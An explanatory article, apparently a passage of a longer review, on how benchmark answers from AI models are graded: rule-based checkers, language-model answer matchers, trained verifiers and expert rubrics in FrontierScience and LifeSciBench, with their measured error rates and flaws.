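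The penalty for leaving out a whole term is reduced because terms in physics often correspond to separate effects. An electric potential, for example, may be the sum of contributions from an external field, a charge and a dipole. The penalty for inserting or deleting a block of x nodes is x if the block has five nodes or fewer, and 5 + 0.6(x − 5) if it has more. The penalty for a missing ten-node term is therefore 8 instead of 10.

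The distance measures how similar two formulas look, which is only loosely related to how correct the physics is. The answer 4mv³/l also scores 49, although its dimensions differ from those of the reference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the score treats all nodes alike and doesn't check dimensions.

They also report that partial credit makes the test about three times as efficient, so that 500 problems are equivalent to about 1,500 marked right or wrong. This estimate seems too high. They measure efficiency by the standard error as a fraction of the score, and partial credit shrinks that fraction simply by raising scores. GPT-4o's standard error rose slightly, from 1.04 to 1.11 points, but its score more than doubled, from 6.9 to 15.4, which counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency. A better test is whether partial credit helps to tell two models apart. At high reasoning effort, o3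 and o4-mini are 2.0 standard errors apart on plain accuracy and 1.8 apart on EED. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 grows from about 0.75 standard errors to 1.3, so the benefit varies a lot between pairs.

EED has a more serious weakness. If anything goes wrong while the program is reading or converting the formula, the score is 0. Ansari and colleagues found a striking case. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P. What is the tension in the rope? GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

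P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18.

The answers are identical, but the model's answer got an EED score of 0. The auditors found 40 correct PHYBench answers that the checker had rejected, including this one. Ansari and colleagues don't say what went wrong, but SymPy can easily do the algebra here, so the program most likely failed to parse the answer and never compared it.

### How often do rule-based checkers reject correct answers?

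Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The questions came from four mathematics datasets and a more general one that includes physics and finance. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted.

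| Checker | Mathematics (range over four datasets) | General science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 86–95% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 88–95% | 47% |

The checkers rarely made the opposite mistake. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

On general science, where the checker accepts 47% of correct answers, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would score about 38%. The share of marks lost also differs between models. On the mathematics datasets, recall was lower for the stronger reasoning models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions that only those models can solve and whose answers the rules handle badly. A rule-based checker may therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

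Other studies find many false rejections. *TinyV* (2025) reports that they affected more than 38% of model responses on a large mathematics dataset. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) shows cases where symbolic comparison fails in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL. According to Ansari and colleagues, these failures involve units and the way numbers are written.

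Xin looked for the causes by testing the checkers without any model. The test rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, then sees whether the checker still accepts it. Any rejection must be an error, so nobody has to judge the answers. On the kinds of rewrite each checker was supposed to handle, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the cases.

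With the library's default settings, 93% of the wrong rejections came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation, such as a full stop after the formula, rather than from difficult mathematics. These errors are easy to fix. Real models produce such variants less often than Xin's test did, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to how many marks a model would lose on a benchmark. They do show that a published score can depend on software settings that papers seldom report.

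A string matcher that ignored punctuation would still reject 45° when the reference answer is π/4. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference uses combinatorial notation for the number of ways to choose four things from n, while the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A checker that can't interpret the notation will reject the model's answer.

### Where rules are still the best choice

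Rule-based scoring works best when the question leaves little freedom over the form of the answer. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to research-level physics problems in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. Each question in their benchmark specifies the symbols, conventions and units to use. The model first solves the problem freely, then puts its final answer into a code template in a separate step, so it doesn't have to handle formatting while doing the physics.

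The checker then handles three types of answer. For numbers, the physicist who wrote the problem sets the tolerance, and exact results must agree to 12 significant digits. For formulas, SymPy tests equivalence, with extra routines for expressions that its standard simplification can't handle. When a formula is too complicated for that or has too many equivalent forms, the model must supply a Python function, which the checker runs on test cases chosen by an expert. Every part of a multi-part answer must be right.

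Running the answer as a function makes its algebraic form irrelevant. With P = 18, both versions of the rope tension come to about 2.449, so the checker can match them without working out that multiplying by √6 turns one into the other. A few well-chosen test values will expose nearly any formula that is really different. The drawback is preparation time. Experts took more than 40 hours on average to create a full CritPt problem, though most of that presumably went on the physics.

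Even this design may not work as intended. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt's 70 test problems. Ansari and colleagues gave the model 56 of those problems with the same wording, and it scored 82.6%. The choice of problems can't explain the difference, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed the other 14. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading. But because the official answers are private, they used a language-model grader and answers worked out by their own experts, and the model's access to tools may also have differed. Without CritPt's marks for individual problems, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from its checker.

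Rule-based checkers like those Huang and colleagues tested are reliable when they accept an answer but much less so when they reject one. The researchers therefore tried applying rules first and passing only the rejected answers to a language model, which raised recall on mathematics by about three percentage points. This method handles easily recognised answers quickly and uses the language model for cases such as checking whether 45° is the same as π/4.

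## Can a language model check a free-text answer against a reference?

A language model can usually recognise that "it binds more tightly" means the same as "the mutation increases binding affinity", which word counting can't do. Answer matching uses a language model to check every answer, not just those that a rule-based checker rejects. Testers can reuse multiple-choice questions for this method, with the correct option as the reference answer.

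### How answer matching works

The tester gives the model the question without the answer options. The model can reason at length but must put its final answer between set markers, so that a program can extract it. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of answers marked 1.

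Chandak and colleagues prompt the matcher to check only whether an answer matches the reference, not whether it is correct. An answer matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference, in any wording. For example, "trypsin" matches the reference "a protease" because trypsin is a kind of protease, but "a protease" doesn't match the reference "trypsin". Numbers have to agree to within 1%, measured as the difference divided by the average of the two.

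On the carrier question, a matcher with these instructions should accept 9.5% and 19/200. It should reject 0.10, the geneticists' approximation, because 0.10 and 0.095 differ by 0.005/0.0975, or 5.1%. Other prompts have different tolerances. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) includes a prompt that follows the official one for FrontierScience's olympiad problems and allows for rounding to one decimal place. A matcher could reasonably accept 0.10 under that rule, since 0.095 rounds to 0.1. That prompt also leaves out the question, so the matcher can't use the question to judge how precise the answer should be.

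### What the reference answer adds

Without a reference, a grader has to rely on its own knowledge of the subject. If the question has only one correct answer, judging a reply this way is often about as hard as answering the question.

One MMLU-Pro question is about the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 ≈ 2.88 J/K. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A matcher only has to compare 2.88 with 0, but a judge without the reference has to account for the surroundings itself. If it makes the same mistake as Gemma, it will accept the wrong answer.

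The advantage can disappear when a question has many correct answers. Suppose the task is to name a compound with the formula C₄H₁₀O and the reference answer is butan-1-ol. Diethyl ether and five other compounds are also correct, but a matcher with only that reference would reject them. A judge without a reference only has to count atoms. The benchmark's developers could list all seven compounds, but many tasks have far too many answers for that. Chandak and colleagues give the example of constructing a graph (a set of points and links) in which the shortest path between two points has a given length. Checking the path length directly is easy, but a matcher would need a list of every suitable graph and a way to tell whether two differently drawn graphs have the same structure.

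In *From Answers to States* (2026), three expert chemists checked a rule-based program's verdicts on steps of chemical reasoning. They agreed with the program on 87.4% of steps. The disagreements were concentrated in tasks such as synthesis planning (working out how to make a molecule), where several routes can be valid.

### The experiment on mathematics problems

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods by testing Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems that also exists in a multiple-choice version. They used a rule-based checker to mark the model's free-text answers and treated its marks as correct. The table shows how well each method agreed with those marks, measured by Scott's π.

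| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Option-by-option verification | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

About half of the answers were correct, so chance agreement is close to 0.5. A π of 0.97 means the grader and the checker agreed on about 98% of answers, and 0.72 means about 86%. The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek-V3 results, because the same model marked the same answers with and without the reference. A matcher several hundred times smaller also did much better than DeepSeek-V3 did without the reference.

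In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model was right with the options and wrong without them. Option-by-option verification gave a total close to the free-text total, but it often counted the model as correct on different questions, which is why its π is only 0.43.

The values for multiple choice and verification are low partly because these methods required the model to try each question again, whereas the matchers and the judge marked the same free-text answers as the checker. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so even the π between two rounds of free-text answers would probably be below 1. That π would be a fairer benchmark for multiple choice than perfect agreement.

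### Human marking on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro

Rule-based checkers already handle most MATH answers well, so it is more useful to test a language model's marking on answers in words, which otherwise have to be marked by hand. Two members of the research team independently marked answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. On GPQA Diamond, each model answered all 198 questions, for 792 answers in total. On MMLU-Pro, each model answered a different 200 questions, for 800 in total. The markers used web search and calculators, and spent about five minutes on the four answers to each GPQA question and about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer.

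They also rated each question on whether it was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had only one correct answer. The analysis used only the questions that both markers judged to meet both criteria, which were 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro.

When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout compared answers to these questions with a reference, they agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, came close. Models that judged without a reference did clearly worse, and multiple choice and option-by-option verification did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false positives, where they accepted answers the humans had marked wrong, which inflates the score of the model being tested.

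Answer matching has only recently become this reliable. Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, agreed with the human marks about as well as multiple choice did, or slightly better.

Other researchers have found similar agreement on general short-answer questions. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people compared 400 answers with their references. The measure of agreement was Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in much the same way as π. It was 0.97 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and one person, 0.93 between Gemini and the other person, and 0.95 between the two people.

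### Effects on scores, rankings and costs

Chandak and colleagues then ran 17 models on both benchmarks with and without the options. Without them, scores on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20 percentage points, and the best model got about 60%. The standard error at that level is about 4.4 points, so chance can't explain the fall, though it could easily explain a gap of a few points between two models.

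The rankings changed too, and some of the changes were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped on GPQA Diamond, and Gemma 3 27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped on MMLU-Pro. One plausible reason is that companies tune their commercial models for conversation, which is closer to free text. The choice of matcher mattered much less. Rankings differed slightly when DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B were the matchers, but not significantly, and the researchers saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers.

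Answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and the models wrote more when they saw options. They typically solved the problem first, then tried again or went through the options if nothing fitted. With the options in view, Gemma did the same entropy calculation as before and then picked 3.2 J/K as the nearest value. These costs cover running the models but not the human work of finding suitable questions. At five minutes per question, one person would need about 16 hours to go through GPQA Diamond, although the selection can be reused for every later model.

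### Which questions and answers the study leaves out

The near-human agreement applies only to questions that survived the filtering. GPQA Diamond lost 36% of its questions, and MMLU-Pro lost far more. DeepSeek-V3 first cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to about 5,500, and human markers then kept 493 from a sample of 800. At those rates, fewer than a third of the original questions would pass both stages. The remaining questions skew towards science, mathematics and engineering, where answers are often numbers, and away from law, history and psychology. This matters less for a science benchmark than for a general one, but it leaves open how well matching works when the answer is an explanation. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test vague answers or lists of answers written to get past the matcher, and any automatic grader may become less reliable once developers have a reason to exploit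 it.

A bigger concern is that the human markers also compared answers with the reference, because they lacked the specialist knowledge to mark most of them without it. If a reference is wrong and a judge correctly accepts a different answer, that counts as a false positive. The comparison is therefore somewhat biased in favour of matching.

The expertise of the humans also matters when a grader is described as "human-level." *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider cases where a model grader had disagreed with them about the relevance of long research answers. The experts deferred to the model significantly more often when the topic was near their field than when it was within it.

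### Marking against the facts instead

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) avoided this bias by hiding the references from its human markers, who looked up the facts themselves. On general-knowledge questions, a matcher that gave yes-or-no verdicts accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected about 20% of the correct ones. In the paper's earlier development data, rejections of correct answers came mostly from incomplete references.

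Errors of this size have a predictable effect on a score. If a is the model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the matcher rejects and l the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured score = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l.

With s = 0.20 and l = 0.03, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.03 ≈ 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores about 72%. The scores rank the two models correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to less than 8. The ranking can be wrong if the matcher is stricter on one model than on the other, for example because that model often gives correct answers that the reference list omits.

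Error rates would probably be lower on science questions that people have checked for a unique answer, because general-knowledge references go out of date and many general-knowledge questions have several acceptable answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen cut the rejection of correct answers from about 20% to 8% by trusting a match with the reference and otherwise giving the grader facts retrieved from Wikipedia. They retrieved these facts using only the question, so the answer couldn't influence which facts came back. However, the acceptance of wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%.

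### Do matchers actually follow the reference?

A matcher may also judge an answer by what it learned in training instead of by the reference. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones. The matcher then graded two answers to each question. It was supposed to accept the one that agreed with the false reference and reject the one that agreed with the original.

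The drops were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2% when the false references were taken at random from other questions. Plausible false references lowered accuracy less, but GPT-4o's still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The graders often rejected an answer that clearly matched the reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the false reference was the grader's own mistaken answer, which suggests that the graders were relying on their own answers instead of the reference. This tendency is strong for scientific facts because they are stable and appear often in training data. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its drop on SciQ with random references from 49 points to 66.

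GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random references, so current matchers may have much less of this problem than the ones in the 2025 grading study. The problem can still occur when nobody has swapped the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the grader ignored the reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer.

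When the reference is right, a matcher that relies on its own knowledge will usually give the same mark as one that follows the reference. The two may disagree if the reference contains an error. The matcher that relies on its own knowledge may well give the fairer mark in that case, but the benchmark's developers are then less likely to notice that the reference needs correcting.

### Trained answer verifiers

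Several groups have trained small models specifically to match answers to references. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected answers from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets, including GPQA. GPT-4o labelled every answer twice, and people checked all the test answers and the harder training answers. The researchers added versions of the answers with rewritten formulas and rephrased final sentences, to teach the verifier to ignore differences in form. They then fine-tuned 14 models on about 43,000 examples.

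Even the smallest verifier, with half a billion parameters, correctly judged 96.9% of the test answers, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o and less than 80% for each rule-based evaluation framework. The verifiers' accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on seven datasets that were not in their training data.

Results are less reassuring for harder scientific cases. For *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,500 answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Of these, 30% are reference answers rewritten with transformations typical of the field, such as factorising a formula or replacing it with a series expansion. At least two people with degrees labelled each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

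| Grader | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All, including general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 75.2 |

Half of the answers are correct, so a grader that guessed would get 50%, and xVerify's physics result is barely better than that. On the rewritten answers alone, GPT-5 was right less than half the time in mathematics and physics. The researchers deliberately kept answers on which five language models had disagreed, so these error rates should not be expected on an ordinary benchmark. The results show that matching is likely to fail mainly where recognising equivalence takes some algebra.

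SCI-Verifier was helped by training on data from the same collection process as the test data. On VerifyBench-Hard, a test from another group, it scored 90.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.4%. SCI-Verifier has a clearer advantage in that its accuracy depends less on the grading prompt. When Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt on VerifyBench-Hard, the accuracy of one general-purpose Qwen3 model fell from 88.7% to 75.4%, while SCI-Verifier-8B lost less than a percentage point. Testers who publish a score from a general-purpose matcher should also publish the prompt.

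A matcher can also use a program to do the algebra. Feng, An and colleagues (2025) found in *CoSineVerifier* that miscalculation was the most common cause of failure among existing verifiers, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model could settle the earlier rope problem numerically. It scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3.

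### Matching in specialist science in 2026

Some newer science benchmarks include their own checks of the matcher. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a test of biological discovery, uses a model to rate from 1 to 5 how well an answer agrees with the reference. The paper compares these ratings with those of three human experts, and the model passes a statistical test of whether it can stand in for a human marker. This result is encouraging, though three experts are a small panel.

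*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, made no errors grading 200 GPQA cases. However, those cases consisted of option letters, exact option text and empty answers, so they were more a test of whether the grader worked at all than of whether it could recognise a paraphrase.

Developers often combine the methods. *ChemInsight* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses exact matching for answers that a program can convert to a standard form and a model grader for short written answers. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) first uses SymPy to check answers to its quantum field theory problems. If SymPy can't establish that two formulas are equivalent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 grades the answer using both the reference answer and the full worked solution. The worked solution can help the model distinguish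 a different convention from a real mistake, which may not be possible from the final formula alone.

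## How are answers scored when there is no single correct one?

Benchmarks that ask for an experimental plan, a critique or a recommendation usually score answers with rubrics. A reference answer is little help for these questions because two good answers can differ in content as well as wording.

Under the ten-point rubric sketched earlier for the carrier question, a model that omits the factor of two but does everything else well loses two points for not using 2pq and one for the wrong final value, and scores 7. FrontierScience counts 7 out of 10 as a success, so the reply would pass despite its wrong answer, which might be acceptable to a teacher but not to a genetic counsellor.

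### Writing and applying a rubric

The specialist who writes the question usually writes the rubric too, and other specialists check both. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe this process for 750 life-science tasks that OpenAI released in June 2026. The 173 writers all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Under their guidelines, each criterion should test a single claim, calculation or decision, a grader should be able to judge it from the reply alone, and no requirement should count twice. Reviewers also check that the rubric has no requirements beyond those in the question.

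Each task needed either a verifiable answer or the agreement of at least 90% of the experts consulted. This makes marking easier, but it presumably also excludes the many research questions on which specialists disagree.

Numerical criteria need a tolerance, as they do in rule-based checkers. One LifeSciBench task is to say what a piece of DNA is designed to do, and an answer earns 12 points if it reports a sequence at least 99% identical to the true one.

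Rubrics can give partial credit by adding up all-or-nothing criteria or by defining levels within a criterion. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a FrontierScience rubric of the second type, for a question about modifying a family of dyes. On one criterion, a reply earns a full point for explaining how the dyes' magnetic resonance signals reflect their electronic structure, and half a point for only describing the signals. The sample reply earns 2.5 points on the six one-point criteria shown. Full marks on the remaining four points would bring it to only 6.5, so it fails. The reply is a fluent overview of how modifications can affect a dye, but it says little about the particular compounds in the question.

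Some rubrics also subtract points for errors. Liu and colleagues write that criteria can reward or penalise, but every criterion in their six published examples has a positive value. Without penalties, a false statement doesn't lower the score unless it conflicts with a criterion. A model could answer the carrier question perfectly, add that carriers will develop the cancer in old age, and still get all ten points.

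### FrontierScience-Research and LifeSciBench

OpenAI developed both of these benchmarks, and they set the pass mark at the same level, but they differ in most other ways.

| | FrontierScience-Research | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 750 |
| Subjects | Physics, chemistry, biology | Life sciences |
| Rubric | 10 points | 25 criteria on average (19,020 in all) |
| Grading | The grader sees the whole rubric and returns one total | The grader judges each criterion separately |
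| Pass mark | 7 points | 70% of points |
| Supporting files | None | In 53% of tasks |
| Web browsing | No | Yes |
| Best pass rate at launch | 25% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5) | 36.1% (GPT-Rosalind) |

The FrontierScience research tasks are problems that a researcher might meet within a larger project, and their writers aimed for each to take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 did far worse on them than on the short-answer set, but the short-answer set is graded only on the final answer, while a research response must earn seven points along the way. Wang and colleagues also had writers discard or rework research questions on which OpenAI's internal models scored highly, so the low scores are partly by design. Nobody has measured how human experts would do, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.2's 25% is far below a good scientist's score or fairly close to it.

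LifeSciBench's pass rate is the figure to compare with 25%. The benchmark also reports an average score, the share of available points a model earns.

| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialist model for the life sciences, earns 11% more points than GPT-5.5 and passes 40% more tasks. A small difference in points can become a larger difference in passes if many replies score near the pass mark. Models with the same average score can also have different pass rates. For example, a model that scored 65% on every task would pass none, while one that scored 100% on half the tasks and 30% on the rest would pass half.

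Whether the average score or the pass rate matters more depends on the user. A scientist who plans to check and complete a draft can get a lot from a reply that earns 60% of the points, but one who wants to use the reply as it stands can't. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time.

An overall ranking also hides a lot of variation between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on average score, but it alone had the top score on 214 of the 750 tasks.

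Scores on FrontierScience-Research have risen since its launch, when The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 18% and Grok 4 at 16%. A May 2026 leaderboard, Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, lists ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. The benchmark has only 60 tasks, so scores in this range have a standard error of up to about six percentage points, and the order of the top two models is uncertain. Neither leaderboard includes the leading models of late 2026.

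The LifeSciBench results also predate the latest models, so 36.1% may no longer be the best score. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a newer version of GPT-Rosalind. The one in the table is apparently the version that OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes as trained further from GPT-5.5. If so, the gap between that version and GPT-5.5 shows roughly how much the specialist training added.

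### What the weights and the pass mark decide

One published LifeSciBench task gives the model data on gene activity at many spots across a slide of cervical cancer tissue. The model must sort the spots into four clusters and name the main cell type in each. It must then recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies, based on which antigens (molecules a drug can target) are more common in the tumour than outside it, and report figures for the recommended targets. The printed criteria add up to 76 points.

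| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifying the clusters | 30 |
| Naming five antigens as possible targets, with figures for one of them | 21 |
| Recommending treatments | 22 |
| Noting that another type of drug, checkpoint inhibitors, may work poorly | 3 |

A reply with full marks for the clusters and antigens gets 51 points (67%) and fails. If it adds the remark about checkpoint inhibitors, it gets 54 points (71%) and passes, even though it recommends no therapy.

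The full rubric is probably even easier to pass. Liu and colleagues note that they left out criteria for the other four antigens' figures. The figures for the first antigen, F3, are worth six points. If the others are worth the same, the full rubric has 100 points and a reply gets 75 for the clusters and antigens alone, which is enough to pass without the remark about checkpoint inhibitors.

On the same assumption, a reply that does what the user asked can fail. Suppose a model identifies the clusters correctly (30 points), reports the right figures for the antigen NECTIN4 (9 points) and recommends the drug that targets it, with the caution the rubric requires (11 points). This reply scores 50 and fails, even though the prompt allows the model to make just one recommendation. With a second correct recommendation, for HER3, it would score exactly 70 and pass. The rubric's author probably expected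 the model to discuss all five antigens before choosing. A scientist might well want that, but the user asked for figures only on the recommended targets.

A defensible recommendation can also earn no points. F3 (tissue factor) is the target of tisotumab vedotin, a drug that US regulators have approved for some advanced cervical cancers. The treatment criteria give no points for recommending it, perhaps because F3 is also present on 80–90% of the non-tumour spots in this sample. That is a reasonable judgement, but another expert might have decided differently.

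The tolerances are uneven too. The rubric accepts any figure from 90% to 100% for the share of tumour spots with F3, and an odds ratio from 11 to 13. (The odds ratio is the odds of finding F3 on a tumour spot divided by the odds of finding it on a non-tumour spot.) If the shares are 98.6% and 86%, the odds ratio is

(0.986/0.014) / (0.86/0.14) ≈ 11.5.

If a model gets 97% instead of 98.6%, its percentage is well within the accepted range, but its odds ratio drops to about 5.3, which is less than half the minimum.

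A DNA-cloning task shows more clearly how a reply can pass and still be useless. The model has to plan how to join three DNA fragments and insert them into a larger piece of DNA. The method, Golden Gate cloning, gives each fragment short single-stranded ends, and neighbouring fragments join because their ends match. The rubric seems to total 100 points, including criteria that the paper omits, and 29 of those points are for the two junctions between the fragments. A plan that gets both junctions wrong and everything else right therefore scores 71 and passes, even if the fragments would never join.

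In a third task, the model judges whether experiments in mice give enough evidence to support an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. Only five of the rubric's 72 points are for concluding that the evidence is insufficient. A reply could list every weakness in the evidence, reach the opposite conclusion and still score 93%.

These are extreme cases, and a model that finds every weakness will usually draw the right conclusion. A benchmark could rule out such cases by making a few criteria compulsory, so that points elsewhere could not make up for missing them.

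### The whole rubric at once, or one criterion at a time?

FrontierScience's grader sees all the criteria together, while LifeSciBench's judges them individually. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested both approaches for RAND, an American research organisation. They compared five ways of using a language model as a grader:

- Put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a score.
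- Have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- Ask about each listed item in a separate prompt, then add up the results.
- Have a model break a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Let a program called DSPy revise the prompt automatically to reduce errors on synthetic answers.

The researchers tried these methods on four sets of replies that people had already marked: school essays, responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), and two biology sets. BioTAQ has 48 written answers about biology techniques, and three PhD biologists marked each answer against a list of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software, and experts scored each attempt from 0 to 6.

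The measure of error was normalised mean absolute error. For each reply, take the difference between the grader's score g and the expert's score e, ignoring its sign. Average these differences over the n replies and divide by R, the length of the scale:

error = (1/n) × Σ|g − e| / R.

An error of zero means perfect agreement with the experts. A grader that was always one point off on a scale from 0 to 6 would have an error of 1/6, or about 0.17. The best result on TwistDNA was an error of 0.038, equivalent to a total of 16 points across the 70 attempts.

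The report's headline finding, that a single rubric prompt cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, reflects the use of a better model. The weaker graders in that comparison, GPT-4.1 nano (on TwistDNA) and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for grading (on HarmBench), also received the whole rubric in one prompt. The table compares the prompting methods on the biology sets with the model held fixed. Lower numbers are better.

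| Grader | BioTAQ, whole rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, whole rubric | TwistDNA, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On TwistDNA, all five models did better with the whole rubric than item by item. On BioTAQ, the two larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric and the three smaller ones did better item by item, though only Claude 3.5 Haiku's difference was large. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once. Item-by-item marking may suit TwistDNA less because its replies are long logs in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

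Scoring was often less accurate when a model split the rubric into separate criteria. GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench rose from 0.098 to 0.235, but hardly changed on the essays. Dev and colleagues tried this method only on those two sets, where the original rubrics describe overall levels of quality. LifeSciBench's experts wrote separate criteria from the start, so this result is weak evidence against their approach.

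The BioTAQ comparison is more relevant, and it mildly favours showing a strong grader the whole rubric at once. But the average LifeSciBench rubric has 25 criteria, more than the longest list in BioTAQ, and Dev and colleagues saw signs that item-by-item marking works better for long lists. Marking each criterion separately also records which ones the grader marked as missed, so the grader's mistakes are easier to find than with a single total out of ten.

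Dev and colleagues also report that the best grader matched or beat non-experts. The evidence is thin because each of the two comparisons used only three people. On BioTAQ, these were research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. Their error was 0.187, about five points higher than GPT-4.1's, but the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between graders. Dev and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more.

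The difference in time and cost is much clearer. Each assistant took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. But matching someone who doesn't know the subject is a low standard for a grader of expert science. The answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small 2023 model, and a current model's mistakes are probably subtler.

### How far can the marks be trusted?

Liu and colleagues had independent experts score a sample of replies with the LifeSciBench rubrics and compared their scores with the automatic ones. They say they report the correlation, the average error and how often the two agreed on a pass, but neither the paper nor the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), gives these figures. The paper also doesn't name the grader. Wang and colleagues write that on FrontierScience the model's judgements "did not meaningfully differ"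 from people's, but they don't give a number.

OpenAI reports in detail on a review by 453 experts, more than 96% of whom agreed that the LifeSciBench tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. This is good evidence about the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers were scored correctly. The scores in the paper come from an automatic grader applying rubrics that experts wrote, although the trade publication R&D World calls the benchmark "externally expert-judged".

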